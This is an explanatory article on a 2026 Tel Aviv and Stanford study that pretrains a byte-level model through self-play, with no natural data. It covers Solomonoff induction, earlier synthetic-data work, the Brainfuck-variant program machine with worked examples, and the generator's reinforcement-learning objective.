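# Training an AI model only on data it generates itself: the Tel Aviv University study of 2026

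## What the study claims, and the terms needed to follow it

Self-play pretraining with zero data is a method of training an AI model without text, images or any other data from the world. Two small models start from random settings. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict what those programs print. The first gets better at writing programs that the second can learn from. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford University published the method in September 2026. They found that the predicting model also got better at predicting real text, images, sound, music, computer code and DNA, although it had trained on none of them.

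### The announcement and the claim

The paper, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, appeared on arXiv, an open online archive of research papers, on 24 September 2026. Its seven authors, from the two universities, include Cowsik, Dolev and Li. Israel Wullman (2026), in *פריצת הדרך הישראלית שעשויה לשנות את עולם ה-AI* ("The Israeli breakthrough that could change the world of AI"), first reported the study on the Israeli news site ynet on 2 November. According to Wullman, Kfir Dolev worked on it as a postdoctoral researcher under Yoav Levine in Tel Aviv, with partners at Stanford. Levine works on large language models and became a senior lecturer in computer science at Tel Aviv University in 2025, according to his staff page there, *Dr. Yoav Levine*.

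The university released a statement on Wednesday 4 November. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) covered it the same day, reporting that a model can improve its predictions "using only data it generates itself". The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli researchers develop AI self teaching method without human-generated data* followed on 7 November. Xinhua's wording is less precise than the paper's, because the exercises come from a second model and from a machine that people designed.

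What the paper claims is more exact. Prediction error on natural data (data that come from the world, such as web text or genomes) falls predictably as the researchers spend more computing power on self-play, and neither model ever trains on natural data. "Predictably" has a technical meaning here. The researchers could fit the error with a simple curve,

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-b} + E,$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $E$ is a floor that more computing does not lower, and $A$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. The number $b$, the scaling exponent, says how fast the part of the error above the floor shrinks. Developers of ordinary language models rely on curves of this shape to estimate how good a larger training run will be. That such a curve should appear for web text when the training contained no text is the surprising part.

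The random starting point matters because if either model had begun as an ordinary language model, it would have brought in traces of human writing, and nobody could have told whether the improvement came from those traces or from self-play. The researchers therefore present the setup as a controlled experiment and a proof of concept, not necessarily as a practical way to build a model. Their models have fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, while commercial systems commonly have thousands of times as many.

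The researchers also say that the method cannot teach a model facts about the world, a limit that both Xinhua and The Jerusalem Post reported. The paper separates two things that a model ordinarily learns together from natural data. Universal structure means patterns that many sources of data share, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Contingent information means facts specific to one world or dataset. A model that has learned from artificial sequences to expect recent material to recur has learned something useful for English, Finnish and a piano score. But it cannot learn from those sequences how English spells "enough" or when the Battle of Hastings took place. Such facts have to come from outside, and the researchers say they do not see their method as a replacement for natural data.

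### Models that predict the next symbol

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for every symbol that could come next. Given "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" or "floor" a high probability and "of" a very low one. A chatbot produces its answers by repeatedly predicting the next symbol, picking a likely one and adding it to the sequence. Most commercial models use fragments of words as their symbols.

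The predicting model in the Tel Aviv study, called the learner, works with bytes. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, and computers store files as bytes. In plain text, the capital letter A is byte 65 and a space is byte 32. In an uncompressed photograph, a single byte can give the brightness of red at one point. Working with bytes makes the wide range of tests possible, because web pages, photographs and recordings all reach the learner as rows of numbers, with no label for what they represent.

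The learner calculates its probabilities using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and everything a model has learned is stored in them. Before training, a random number generator sets the weights, which is called "random initialization". At that point, the model's predictions are about as good as assigning equal probability to all 256 bytes.

Training changes the weights in small moves called gradient steps. The model reads a sequence and predicts each byte from the bytes before it. Comparing the predictions with what actually came next yields a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave the right bytes low probabilities. Calculus then supplies, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these sensitivities is the gradient, and a step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

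$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of each step. Practical training methods refine this rule but keep the same idea. Each step achieves very little, so training takes a great many. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct answer is always the next byte in the sequence. A model can therefore train on any sequence, including one that a program has just printed.

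### Bits per byte

The study reports nearly all of its results as prediction error in bits per byte. If the model gave probability $p$ to the byte that came next, its error on that byte is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that spreads probability evenly over all 256 possible byte values gives the correct one a probability of 1/256, so its error is 8 bits. A probability of 1/8 gives an error of 3 bits, and a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and the error is zero only when the model gives the correct byte a probability of 1.

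The score for a file of $N$ bytes is the average payment:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i .$$

Suppose a model predicts three bytes and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/256, 1/8 and 1/2. These probabilities correspond to 8, 3 and 1 bits, so the model's score is the average, 12/3 = 4 bits per byte.

This number also shows how well the model could compress a file. A compressor can use the model's predictions to store likely bytes in few bits and unlikely ones in many. At 8 bits per byte, the compressed file is as long as the original, and at 4 it is about half as long. These lengths exclude the model itself, which is also needed to unpack the file.

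A model can score worse than 8 bits, the result of blind guessing, if it makes confident but wrong predictions. For example, a model that gives the correct byte a probability of only 1/4096 scores 12 bits on that byte.

The other is that a score well below 8 may reflect very little learning, so any score has to be compared with what a simple predictor would get on the same data. The researchers' DNA test uses only eight of the 256 byte values, one for each of the four bases in upper and lower case. A predictor that had learned only this, and no pattern in the order of the bases, would give each of the eight a probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits per byte. Beating 8 on DNA is therefore a weak result, much less interesting than beating 3. On truly random bytes, by contrast, no predictor can average less than 8.

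### Pretraining, synthetic data and zero-shot tests

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in making a language model. The model trains on an enormous collection of text, often with images and sound, and acquires most of its general ability. Later stages shape it for a purpose such as answering questions. Pretraining normally needs large amounts of natural data, and people still do most of the collecting and filtering. The Tel Aviv and Stanford researchers wanted to know whether a system could produce its own training material, so that the supply would depend on computing power rather than on how much people have written.

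Synthetic data is data that a program or a model has produced. Training on it has a mixed reputation, mostly because of one well-known result. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Gal and colleagues (2024) found that training models indiscriminately on the output of other models causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution (its rarer content) disappear. A model that imitates human text slightly under-represents the rarer content, a second model trained on the first one's output sees even less of that content, and after enough generations it is gone. They named the effect model collapse and showed it in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

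That finding does not refute the Tel Aviv study, because self-play from random weights does not suffer from model collapse. Model collapse is the gradual loss of an original through repeated copying, and this kind of self-play has no human original to lose. The learner's exercises also come from running programs, not from one model imitating another's text. A program that prints 1, 3, 5, 7 prints exactly the same numbers in the thousandth cycle of training as in the first. Self-play can still go wrong in other ways, for instance if the exercises become too easy or turn into noise.

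The researchers used zero-shot tests to find out whether training on artificial sequences helps with natural data. In a zero-shot test, a model is given a kind of data it was never trained on. Here the learner reads real bytes and predicts each next one while its weights stay fixed, and the researchers record its bits per byte.

A model can still adapt to its input while its weights stay fixed. When the learner predicts the two-hundredth byte of a photograph, it can use any regularity in the previous 199. Working out a rule from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Wullman reports, as one of the study's findings, that the model could infer the rule behind examples shown during a test without further training. In-context learning probably also explains much of how a learner that has never seen a photograph can predict one at all. The learner may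 rely less on knowledge about images than on a tendency to look for patterns in whatever it reads.

### Two models that train together

The generator, the model that supplies the exercises, needs different training from the learner. The learner's predictions can always be checked against a right answer, the byte that came next, but nobody can say in advance which program the generator should write. The researchers therefore train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical score (the reward) for each attempt and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use the same approach to train programs that play games, where the score can be a win or a loss.

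The term "self-play" also comes from games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. In the Tel Aviv study, the generator's reward depends on how well its sequences fit what the learner has recently been learning. The two models are not opponents as in a game, because the generator gets no reward simply because the learner fails or a sequence is hard.

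Each round of training goes roughly as follows. The generator writes a batch of short programs, and a very simple computer runs them. Each program prints a sequence of bytes. The learner tries to predict those sequences and takes gradient steps to improve. The generator then receives its rewards and takes its own gradient steps, so the next round begins with a slightly better learner and a generator slightly better suited to it. Press accounts of the university's statement leave out the programs. Xinhua, for example, describes one model as "creating symbol sequences" directly. The programs matter because one only half a dozen characters long can print an endless, strictly regular sequence that a small untrained model could hardly have written byte by byte. The programming language and the machine that runs it also determine what kinds of exercise the generator can produce.

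## Choosing where the artificial data come from

To train a model without natural data, researchers must first decide what will produce the sequences. A random number generator needs very little computation, but its bytes contain no pattern to learn. A short fixed list of patterns can be learned, but the model soon has nothing more to learn from it. The Tel Aviv and Stanford researchers based their source on a theory of prediction more than sixty years old, in which a computer runs programs chosen at random.

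### Predicting with every program at once

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff wanted a general method for continuing a long sequence of symbols when the sequence itself is the only evidence. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models of how to do it, and one of them rests on a universal machine: a simple computer that can, given enough time and memory, run any computation. The method, now known as Solomonoff induction, takes every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far and looks at what each would print next. The programs disagree, so each counts according to its length, and short programs count most. If $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, its weight is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the probability of a sequence $x$ is the sum

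$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, and $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$ makes it print something that starts with $x$. The predicted probability of $a$ coming next is $M(xa)/M(x)$, the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one.

The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing program $p$ by flipping a coin once for each bit. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 3, 5, 7 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program keeps adding two, and a 25-bit program stores the four numbers as a list, followed by a 4. The first gets $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the weight of the second, so the prediction is 9 with near certainty. When all programs are included, the sum has infinitely many terms, but the shortest program usually makes up most of it, as *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) points out. This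 way of assigning probabilities is the universal prior. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes it as "in some sense universal", in that it gives some weight to every pattern a computer could produce.

There is a short argument for why such a broad method should work. If a program of $N$ bits generates a sequence of zeros and ones, a predictor that always guesses the next symbol predicted by the programs with more total weight makes at most $N$ mistakes, however long the sequence runs. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs that predicted it, which hold at least half of the remaining weight, so at most $2^{-k}$ is left after $k$ mistakes. The true program is never eliminated and has a weight of $2^{-N}$, so $k$ cannot exceed $N$.

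The result depends on the choice of machine, as Solomonoff discussed in 1964. On a machine with a one-symbol instruction for "triple this number", the powers of three have a short program and a high prior probability. On another machine, the same program might be several times longer. The difference becomes negligible over an infinite sequence, because one universal machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length. But the choice still matters for a small model that sees a few thousand bytes at a time.

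### Why nobody can run the method exactly, and how a network can imitate it

No computer can work out $M(x)$. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever, and outputs can be infinitely long. The programs that run forever are the main obstacle. If a program has printed nothing after a billion steps, no general procedure can determine whether it ever will, so nobody can know which programs belong in the sum. Solomonoff nevertheless maintains, in the abstract of a 2009 paper included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

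One solution is to cap the length of the programs, the number of steps they may run and the length of the output, which makes the sum finite. The sum is still far too large to compute for every prediction, but it is easy to sample from. One writes a program by flipping coins, runs it until it hits a limit, and keeps what it printed. Sequences that begin with $x$ then appear with a frequency equal to the capped version of $M(x)$.

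Training a network on such samples pushes it towards the predictions of the capped Solomonoff method. If nine in ten sampled sequences that begin 1, 3, 5 continue with 7, the loss described in the previous section is lowest, on average, for a model that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 at that point. The same is true after every other beginning. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore match the method's predictions without running any programs at prediction time, because its weights would store the results of the search through programs done during training.

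Real networks fall short of the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what the shortfall costs. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss over a whole sequence, in bits, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the source that produced the test data. For a perfect predictor, the total squared error on that source is at most of the order of $\log_2(1/w)$. For the imperfect one, the bound becomes

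$$\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w},$$

up to a constant factor. With an excess of 0.01 bits and a source of weight one in a thousand, both terms are about 10. For a source of weight one in a million, the first term is 20 and the second is 10,000.

Li and Teng also proved that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. If an opening occurs once in a million sequences and the network's next 10,000 predictions after it are spoiled, the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on the one source that always begins that way, all 10,000 predictions are useless. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight, the damage is only of order $\eta$, so a network can perform very well on fresh random programs and still fail badly on a rare source.

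This matters for the choice of source because any program that prints English prose or a photograph is very long, so its prior weight is tiny. The theorem gives a worst case, and a trained network may do better. Still, Li and Teng take the theorem as a reason to aim synthetic data at important kinds of task that are rare under the original distribution.

### Two earlier attempts

Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, were the first to train networks on the outputs of a universal machine. Their machine had seven instructions and 200 memory cells. It ran each program for 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, the largest with 4.7 million weights, for 500,000 training steps of 128 sequences each.

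Larger networks predicted the outputs of new random programs better. The researchers could not calculate the exact Solomonoff prediction, so they used shortened versions of the programs to calculate an upper limit on its loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so the result does not show how close they came to the ideal. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other artificial data. The transformers (the type of network behind current language models) were somewhat more accurate than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The tests included no text, images or other natural data.

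Only 0.02% of the random programs passed the researchers' own filter for interesting output, which rejected outputs that were too short or too repetitive. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to the programs that passed, in which each instruction depended on the previous two, and drew new programs from it. Of these, 2.5% passed the filter. The researchers had not yet retrained their networks on the improved mixture when the paper appeared.

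A theorem in the same paper shows that a source of programs can depart from coin flipping and still be universal if it is computable, gives every program a probability above zero and lets no single endless program keep a fixed share of the probability. Cowsik and Dolev's generator relies on this freedom. However, the guarantee applies to infinite data. The theorem allows a program to have a probability of one in $10^{30}$, but in practice such a program will never appear in a training run.

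*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) went further and tested on real data. Bloem, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that a computer can enrich random noise by adding structure, which a learner needs. This answers the old objection that processing a signal can never add information to it. For example, a monkey typing at random is more likely to produce Shakespeare on a computer than on a typewriter, because it only has to hit upon a program that prints the text, and that program is shorter than the text itself.

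Another objection is that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no predictor beats any other on average over all conceivable data. Bloem responds by assuming that the data come from a process a computer could simulate, with some randomness mixed in. The theorem does not apply to data restricted in this way, and it is hard to think of a dataset that doesn't fit the assumption.

Instead of programs, Bloem used untrained LSTMs with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. The procedure starts with a pool of sequences, half of them pure noise and half a single character repeated. A new random LSTM reads some of these and writes replacements, which go back into the pool. Later LSTMs may read those replacements, so each pass adds another layer of computation. Meanwhile, a transformer trains on about 20 million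 sequences drawn from the pool, each 512 characters long.

Bloem then tested the transformers zero-shot on Wikipedia, a German book and the source code of two software projects. They scored well below 8 bits per character, and the larger ones did better. They also beat a Markov model, a simple predictor that counts which characters followed the last few in the same passage. As with DNA, that comparison is more informative than a score below 8 bits. The Markov model did better on most of Bloem's artificial tests, however. One test was six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A short program could predict it perfectly from the seventh bit on, but the transformers did not solve it. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for the method as built.

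Further training on real data also went faster. On Wikipedia and on the code of the Linux operating system, a transformer that had trained on the artificial sequences reached its final level about a million sequences sooner than one starting from random weights, and both ended at a similar level. That figure doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences used beforehand. Bloem justifies this extra training by arguing that one such model could be reused for many tasks.

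So zero-shot transfer from artificial to real data, and improvement with size, were known before the self-play study. Bloem also tried the DeepMind group's universal machine as a source, with its limits raised up to 250-fold, and random LSTMs still did better. Bloem suggests one possible reason is that LSTMs run on graphics processors and so do more computation in the same time. Another is that the patterns they tend to produce may happen to resemble language more closely.

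### The machine in the self-play study

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, returned to programs. Their machine has a tape, a row of memory cells that each hold one byte and start at 0, and a head that stands at one cell at a time. Its language is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language from 1993, with eight instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
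|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the head one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Raise or lower the number in the current cell by one |
| `[` | If the current cell holds 0, skip to just after the matching `]` |
| `]` | Go back to the matching `[` |
| `,` | Put a random byte in the current cell |
| `.` | Print the current cell |

With unlimited time and memory, these eight commands are enough for any computation. The researchers added ten single-letter shortcuts for combinations that human Brainfuck programmers often use, because preliminary experiments suggested that they made self-play more efficient. Some clear a cell, set it to 16 or move its value to a neighbour. Others move the head to the next empty cell or print a stored string. The examples below use `L`, which adds three times the current cell's value to the cell on the right and empties the current cell, and `C`, which adds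 the current cell's value to each of the two cells on the right and empties the current cell. A nineteenth symbol, `F`, marks the end of a program.

Most programming languages would be unsuitable here. A random string of characters is almost never a valid Python program, for example, so a generator with random weights would produce almost nothing but error messages and would have nothing to learn from. Every string runs on this machine. The machine ignores unmatched brackets. The tape is circular, so a head that moves off one end comes back at the other, and adding 1 to a cell that holds 255 returns it to 0. A run stops when the program ends, reaches its step limit or has printed enough bytes. If the program ends early, the machine fills the rest of the output with zeros.

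### Three programs, step by step

The program `+[.++]` prints the odd numbers from 1 to 255 over and over. The first `+` raises the current cell from 0 to 1. The cell is not 0, so the machine enters the loop, which prints the cell's value, adds two and repeats until the cell holds 0. Adding two to an odd number gives another odd number, and 255 wraps round to 1, so the cell never holds 0 and the loop never ends. With one `+` fewer inside the loop, the program would print every number from 1 to 255, then reach 0 and stop.

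The sequences a machine can produce depend on small details of its design. On Grau-Moya and colleagues' machine, where numbers wrap round to 0 at 17, the program `+[.++]` stops after outputting 15, because adding two gives 0.

The study's example of a geometric sequence is `+[.L>]`. The program again puts 1 in a cell and prints it. `L` then empties that cell and puts 3 in the next one, and `>` moves the head there. The next pass prints 3 and puts 9 in the cell after that. The output is 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and then 217, which is 729 with 256 subtracted twice.

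The Fibonacci example, leaving out a stray bracket that the machine ignores, is `,[.C>.C>]`. In a Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the two before it. The comma puts a random byte in the first cell, and the rest prints a cell, adds its value to the next two and moves on. If the random byte is 1, the tape develops like this:

| Printed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
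| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

By the time the head reaches a cell, the two cells before it have each added their value to it, which is the Fibonacci rule. If the random byte is 7, the same program prints 7, 7, 14, 21, 35, 56. One program can therefore produce many sequences that follow the same rule with different numbers. Nearly every starting byte works, but 0 makes the machine skip the loop and print nothing, and 128 ends the loop after two numbers because twice 128 wraps round to 0.

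Such families are better training data for the learner than single sequences. The learner could memorise 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, but that would not help when the next sequence starts from 94, so it has to rely on in-context learning.

The program also repeats `.C>`, which keeps it from stopping early. The shorter `,[.C>]` follows the same rule but checks for 0 at every cell. Starting from 1, it would stop at the 192nd number, which is a multiple of 256 and so is stored as 0. The longer version checks only every other cell and skips that one.

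Random bytes can also ruin an exercise. The program `+[>,.<]` prints nothing but fresh random bytes until it runs out of time.

### How rare a given program is

The simplest way to draw programs is to pick each symbol at random, with equal chances, until `F` comes up. The probability of a program is then $19^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length including the `F`. This is the study's version of the universal prior, with 19 symbols in place of two bits. For `+[.++]`, six symbols and an end mark, it gives

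$$19^{-7} = \frac{1}{893{,}871{,}739},$$

or about one in 894 million.

Random programs print the odd numbers more often than that figure suggests. The loop in `+[.++]` never ends, so nothing written after it runs, and every program that begins with those six symbols prints the same output. The chance of drawing such a program is $19^{-6}$, about one in 47 million. Many other programs print other arithmetic sequences, such as `-[.--]`, which counts down from 255 in twos, and `+[.++++]`, which counts up in fours. When Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million random programs, 1,526 of them printed an arithmetic sequence, about one in 107,000. Given the odds of drawing it, the exact program `+[.++]` was probably not in the sample.

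The shortcuts make some programs more likely and others less likely. Without `L`, the geometric program becomes `+[.[->+++<]>]`, which has 13 symbols. If symbols were drawn only from the eight basic instructions and the end mark, its probability would be $9^{-14}$, or one in 23 trillion, so the shortcut makes it about 25,600 times as likely. But a larger alphabet makes each symbol less likely, which makes programs that use no shortcuts rarer. The program `+[.++]` would have a probability of one in 4.8 million without the shortcuts, and is 187 times as rare with them.

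### Random programs, random grammars or a generator that learns

Random programs have the strongest theory behind them. Every pattern the machine can produce has some chance of appearing, and nobody has to decide which patterns are worth learning, except through the design of the machine. Random programs also need no training. But many of them are wasted, because only two of the 19 symbols, `.` and the string-printing shortcut `V`, print anything. In a third of all draws, the end mark comes up before either of them, so the output is all zeros. Many of the remaining programs print a few bytes and stop.

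Random grammars avoid most of that waste. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings by replacing placeholders, with a probability for each rule. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to a placeholder regardless of the symbols around it. For example, a grammar might have one placeholder, S, and two rules. The first replaces S with "ab" with probability 0.6, and the second replaces it with "aSb" with probability 0.4. The first rule alone gives "ab". Using the second rule once and then the first gives "aabb", with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and using the second rule twice before the first gives "aaabbb". Every "a" has a matching "b", and the pairs are nested like brackets in a formula or clauses in a sentence.

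Cowsik and colleagues drew their grammars at random as well. Each has one to eight placeholders and uses 2 to 16 different byte values. Every placeholder gets one to four rules, and each rule replaces it with one to four symbols, about half of them bytes and the rest further placeholders. A repair step ensures that every placeholder can eventually be turned into bytes alone. The grammar then produces strings of up to 64 bytes, one after another, until they fill a training sequence of 4,095 bytes. The next sequence gets a new grammar.

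Nearly every sequence made by a context-free grammar has some of the kind of structure common in text and computer code. The drawback is that people chose this kind of structure. A context-free grammar can produce a string followed by its mirror image, but none can produce all the strings that consist of an arbitrary string followed by an identical copy, and only those. These grammars also don't do arithmetic on their symbols, so they can't normally express a rule like "add two each time". In the study's tests, the grammars did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and sound.

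A trainable generator draws from the same programs as the random source, but it can change their odds. If programs with a loop around a print instruction turn out to be useful, it can write more of them and fewer that print nothing. Grau-Moya and colleagues' statistical model did something similar, but it learned from a filter that people had written and stayed fixed afterwards. The self-play generator keeps changing along with the learner, which matters because an exercise loses its value once the learner has mastered it. A program that prints the odd numbers, for example, is useful early in training but not later.

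This flexibility requires more computing power because there is a second model to train. Unlike the fixed sources, a generator can also end up producing only a narrow set of programs. The researchers limit this risk by starting the generator close to the uniform odds of $19^{-\ell}$, so self-play is at first almost the same as drawing programs at random, and by penalising the generator throughout training for moving away from those odds.

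## Running one round of training

The generator and the learner in the self-play study are two transformers with identical architectures that follow the design of Meta's Llama language models. The largest versions have 24.4 million weights. Their context, the most they can process at once, is 4,096 bytes. In the longest runs, the learner trains on 34.36 billion bytes of program output, or about 8.4 million full-length sequences. Bloem's transformers trained on less than a third as much data, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks on about half as much.

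Each round adds 1,024 new programs, so a long run takes thousands of rounds. Every round has four steps: assembling a pool of programs, running them, training the learner on the outputs, and updating the generator.

### Assembling the pool and training the learner

Most of the new programs are fresh ones, which the generator writes one symbol at a time, as a language model writes text, until it produces the end mark. Mutated programs take the place of some fresh ones. They are copies of programs that earned a reward earlier, each with a single symbol replaced, inserted or deleted. The researchers also add replayed programs to the pool, drawing them at random, with equal chances, from a bank of all the fresh and mutated programs from earlier rounds. At round 4,000, about half of the replayed programs are therefore more than 2,000 rounds old.

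The machine then runs every program in the pool, including the replayed ones, which get new random bytes. The Fibonacci program from the previous section might start from 7 in one round and from 94 when it is replayed, so the learner trains on the same rule with different numbers.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced a similar mixture in ACCEL, an algorithm that uses new, replayed and edited levels of a simulated environment. ACCEL trains its agent only on replayed levels, so a new level has to score well before the agent learns from it. The self-play learner instead trains on the whole pool, including programs that turn out to be useless.

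The learner takes one ordinary gradient step to lower its loss, which is the mean prediction error over everything the programs in the pool printed. All programs count equally in this loss, whatever their reward. The reward affects the learner only indirectly, by influencing which programs appear in later rounds.

This loss is a poor measure of progress because the pool keeps changing. It falls when the learner improves, but it also falls when the generator writes easier programs. In a healthy run it can rise for a while as the programs get harder. Measuring the learner's improvement requires testing it on fixed data.

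### The generator's objective

Each program now has a reward. The next section explains how the researchers compute it, but for the generator's update only the number matters.

The generator can't follow the slope of the reward in the way that the learner follows the slope of its loss. Changing one symbol of a program can change the whole output, and there is nothing halfway between `+` and `[`. That is another reason to train it by reinforcement learning. In outline, the update tries to increase

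$$J(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g_\phi}[r(x)]}_{\text{expected reward}}-\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g_\phi\,\|\,p_0)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_i w_i\log g_\phi(x_i)}_{\text{imitation}} .$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights, $g_\phi(x)$ is the probability that it writes program $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $p_0$ is the universal prior. The numbers $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the second and third terms count.

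**Expected reward.** Without this term the generator would have no reason to prefer one program to another. With nothing else, though, it would tend to narrow to a few programs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

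$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j .$$

If two programs both earn 0.4 more than the average, and one has a probability of 2% and the other 1%, the right-hand side is 0.008 − 0.004 = 0.004. The gap between them therefore widens even though they are equally good. The more likely program comes up more often and gets more updates, which makes it even more likely.

The proof assumes fixed rewards, but in self-play they change. When a program becomes very common in the pool, the learner should soon have little left to learn from it, and the program's reward should then fall. That should slow the narrowing, but by then the generator may have stopped writing other programs.

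**The KL penalty.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_\phi\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x g_\phi(x)\ln\frac{g_\phi(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

Suppose the generator raises the probability of `+[.++]` from one in 894 million, its value under the prior, to one in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is then about 13.7. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the program's reward falls by 0.137.

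The best possible generator under the first two terms has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in general:

$$g^*(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} .$$

So the prior stays in place, and each program's share of it grows with its reward. If two programs of equal length earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 148 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. At 0.01 the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, and the weaker program has effectively disappeared. In theory its probability never reaches zero, which is one of the conditions in Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem for a source to stay universal.

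A real network may be unable to represent this ideal distribution. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with a small $\beta$ then tends towards a model with very few outputs, because the network can represent such a model and it still earns the reward. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that the penalty only opposes this narrowing, so someone has to tune it. If $\beta$ is too large, the generator hardly changes and self-play does little more than draw programs at random.

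**The advantage.** The update does not use raw rewards. It follows GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models to reason, and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the batch and $s$ the standard deviation. For a chatbot, the comparison is between several answers to the same question. The generator has no question to answer, so the comparison covers the whole batch.

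The rewards in this study are never negative, so updates using raw rewards would make the model more likely to generate nearly every program in the batch. Subtracting the mean bases the updates on how far each reward is above or below average. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates similar in size when rewards generally shrink or grow during a run.

The division discards information about how far apart the rewards are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 yield the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. A batch of almost equally useful programs therefore still causes a full-sized update to the generator, based on differences that may be accidental. In the paper's experiments, a language model improved faster without the division. However, the choice may not matter much. *Magistral* (2025), on training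 a reasoning model, compared two ways of normalizing advantages against no normalization and found no significant difference.

**The importance ratio.** Replayed programs come from an earlier version of the generator, so their frequency in the pool no longer matches what the current version would write. The correction is to multiply each program's contribution by

$$\rho(x)=\frac{g_{\text{now}}(x)}{g_{\text{then}}(x)} .$$

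If the generator once had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a program and now has a 1 in 4,000 chance, the program counts a quarter as much. Without this ratio, old programs would influence the generator as if it were still as likely to write them.

The ratio is a product over all the symbols in a program, so it can become extreme. If every symbol has become 20% more likely, the ratio is 3.6 for a program of 7 symbols and 237 for one of 30. The study takes the idea of using one ratio for a whole sequence from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That paper avoids extreme ratios by taking the nth root for a sequence of n symbols, which would give 1.2 in both examples. It also ignores any sequence whose ratio would carry the update more than a few hundredths of a percent away from 1. The self-play study uses neither the root nor such tight limits.

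The ratio may not be needed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a large language model on mathematics with and without importance weights in the style of Zheng and colleagues, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. But this result may not carry over to self-play, where the ratio has more to correct because the replayed programs can be thousands of rounds old.

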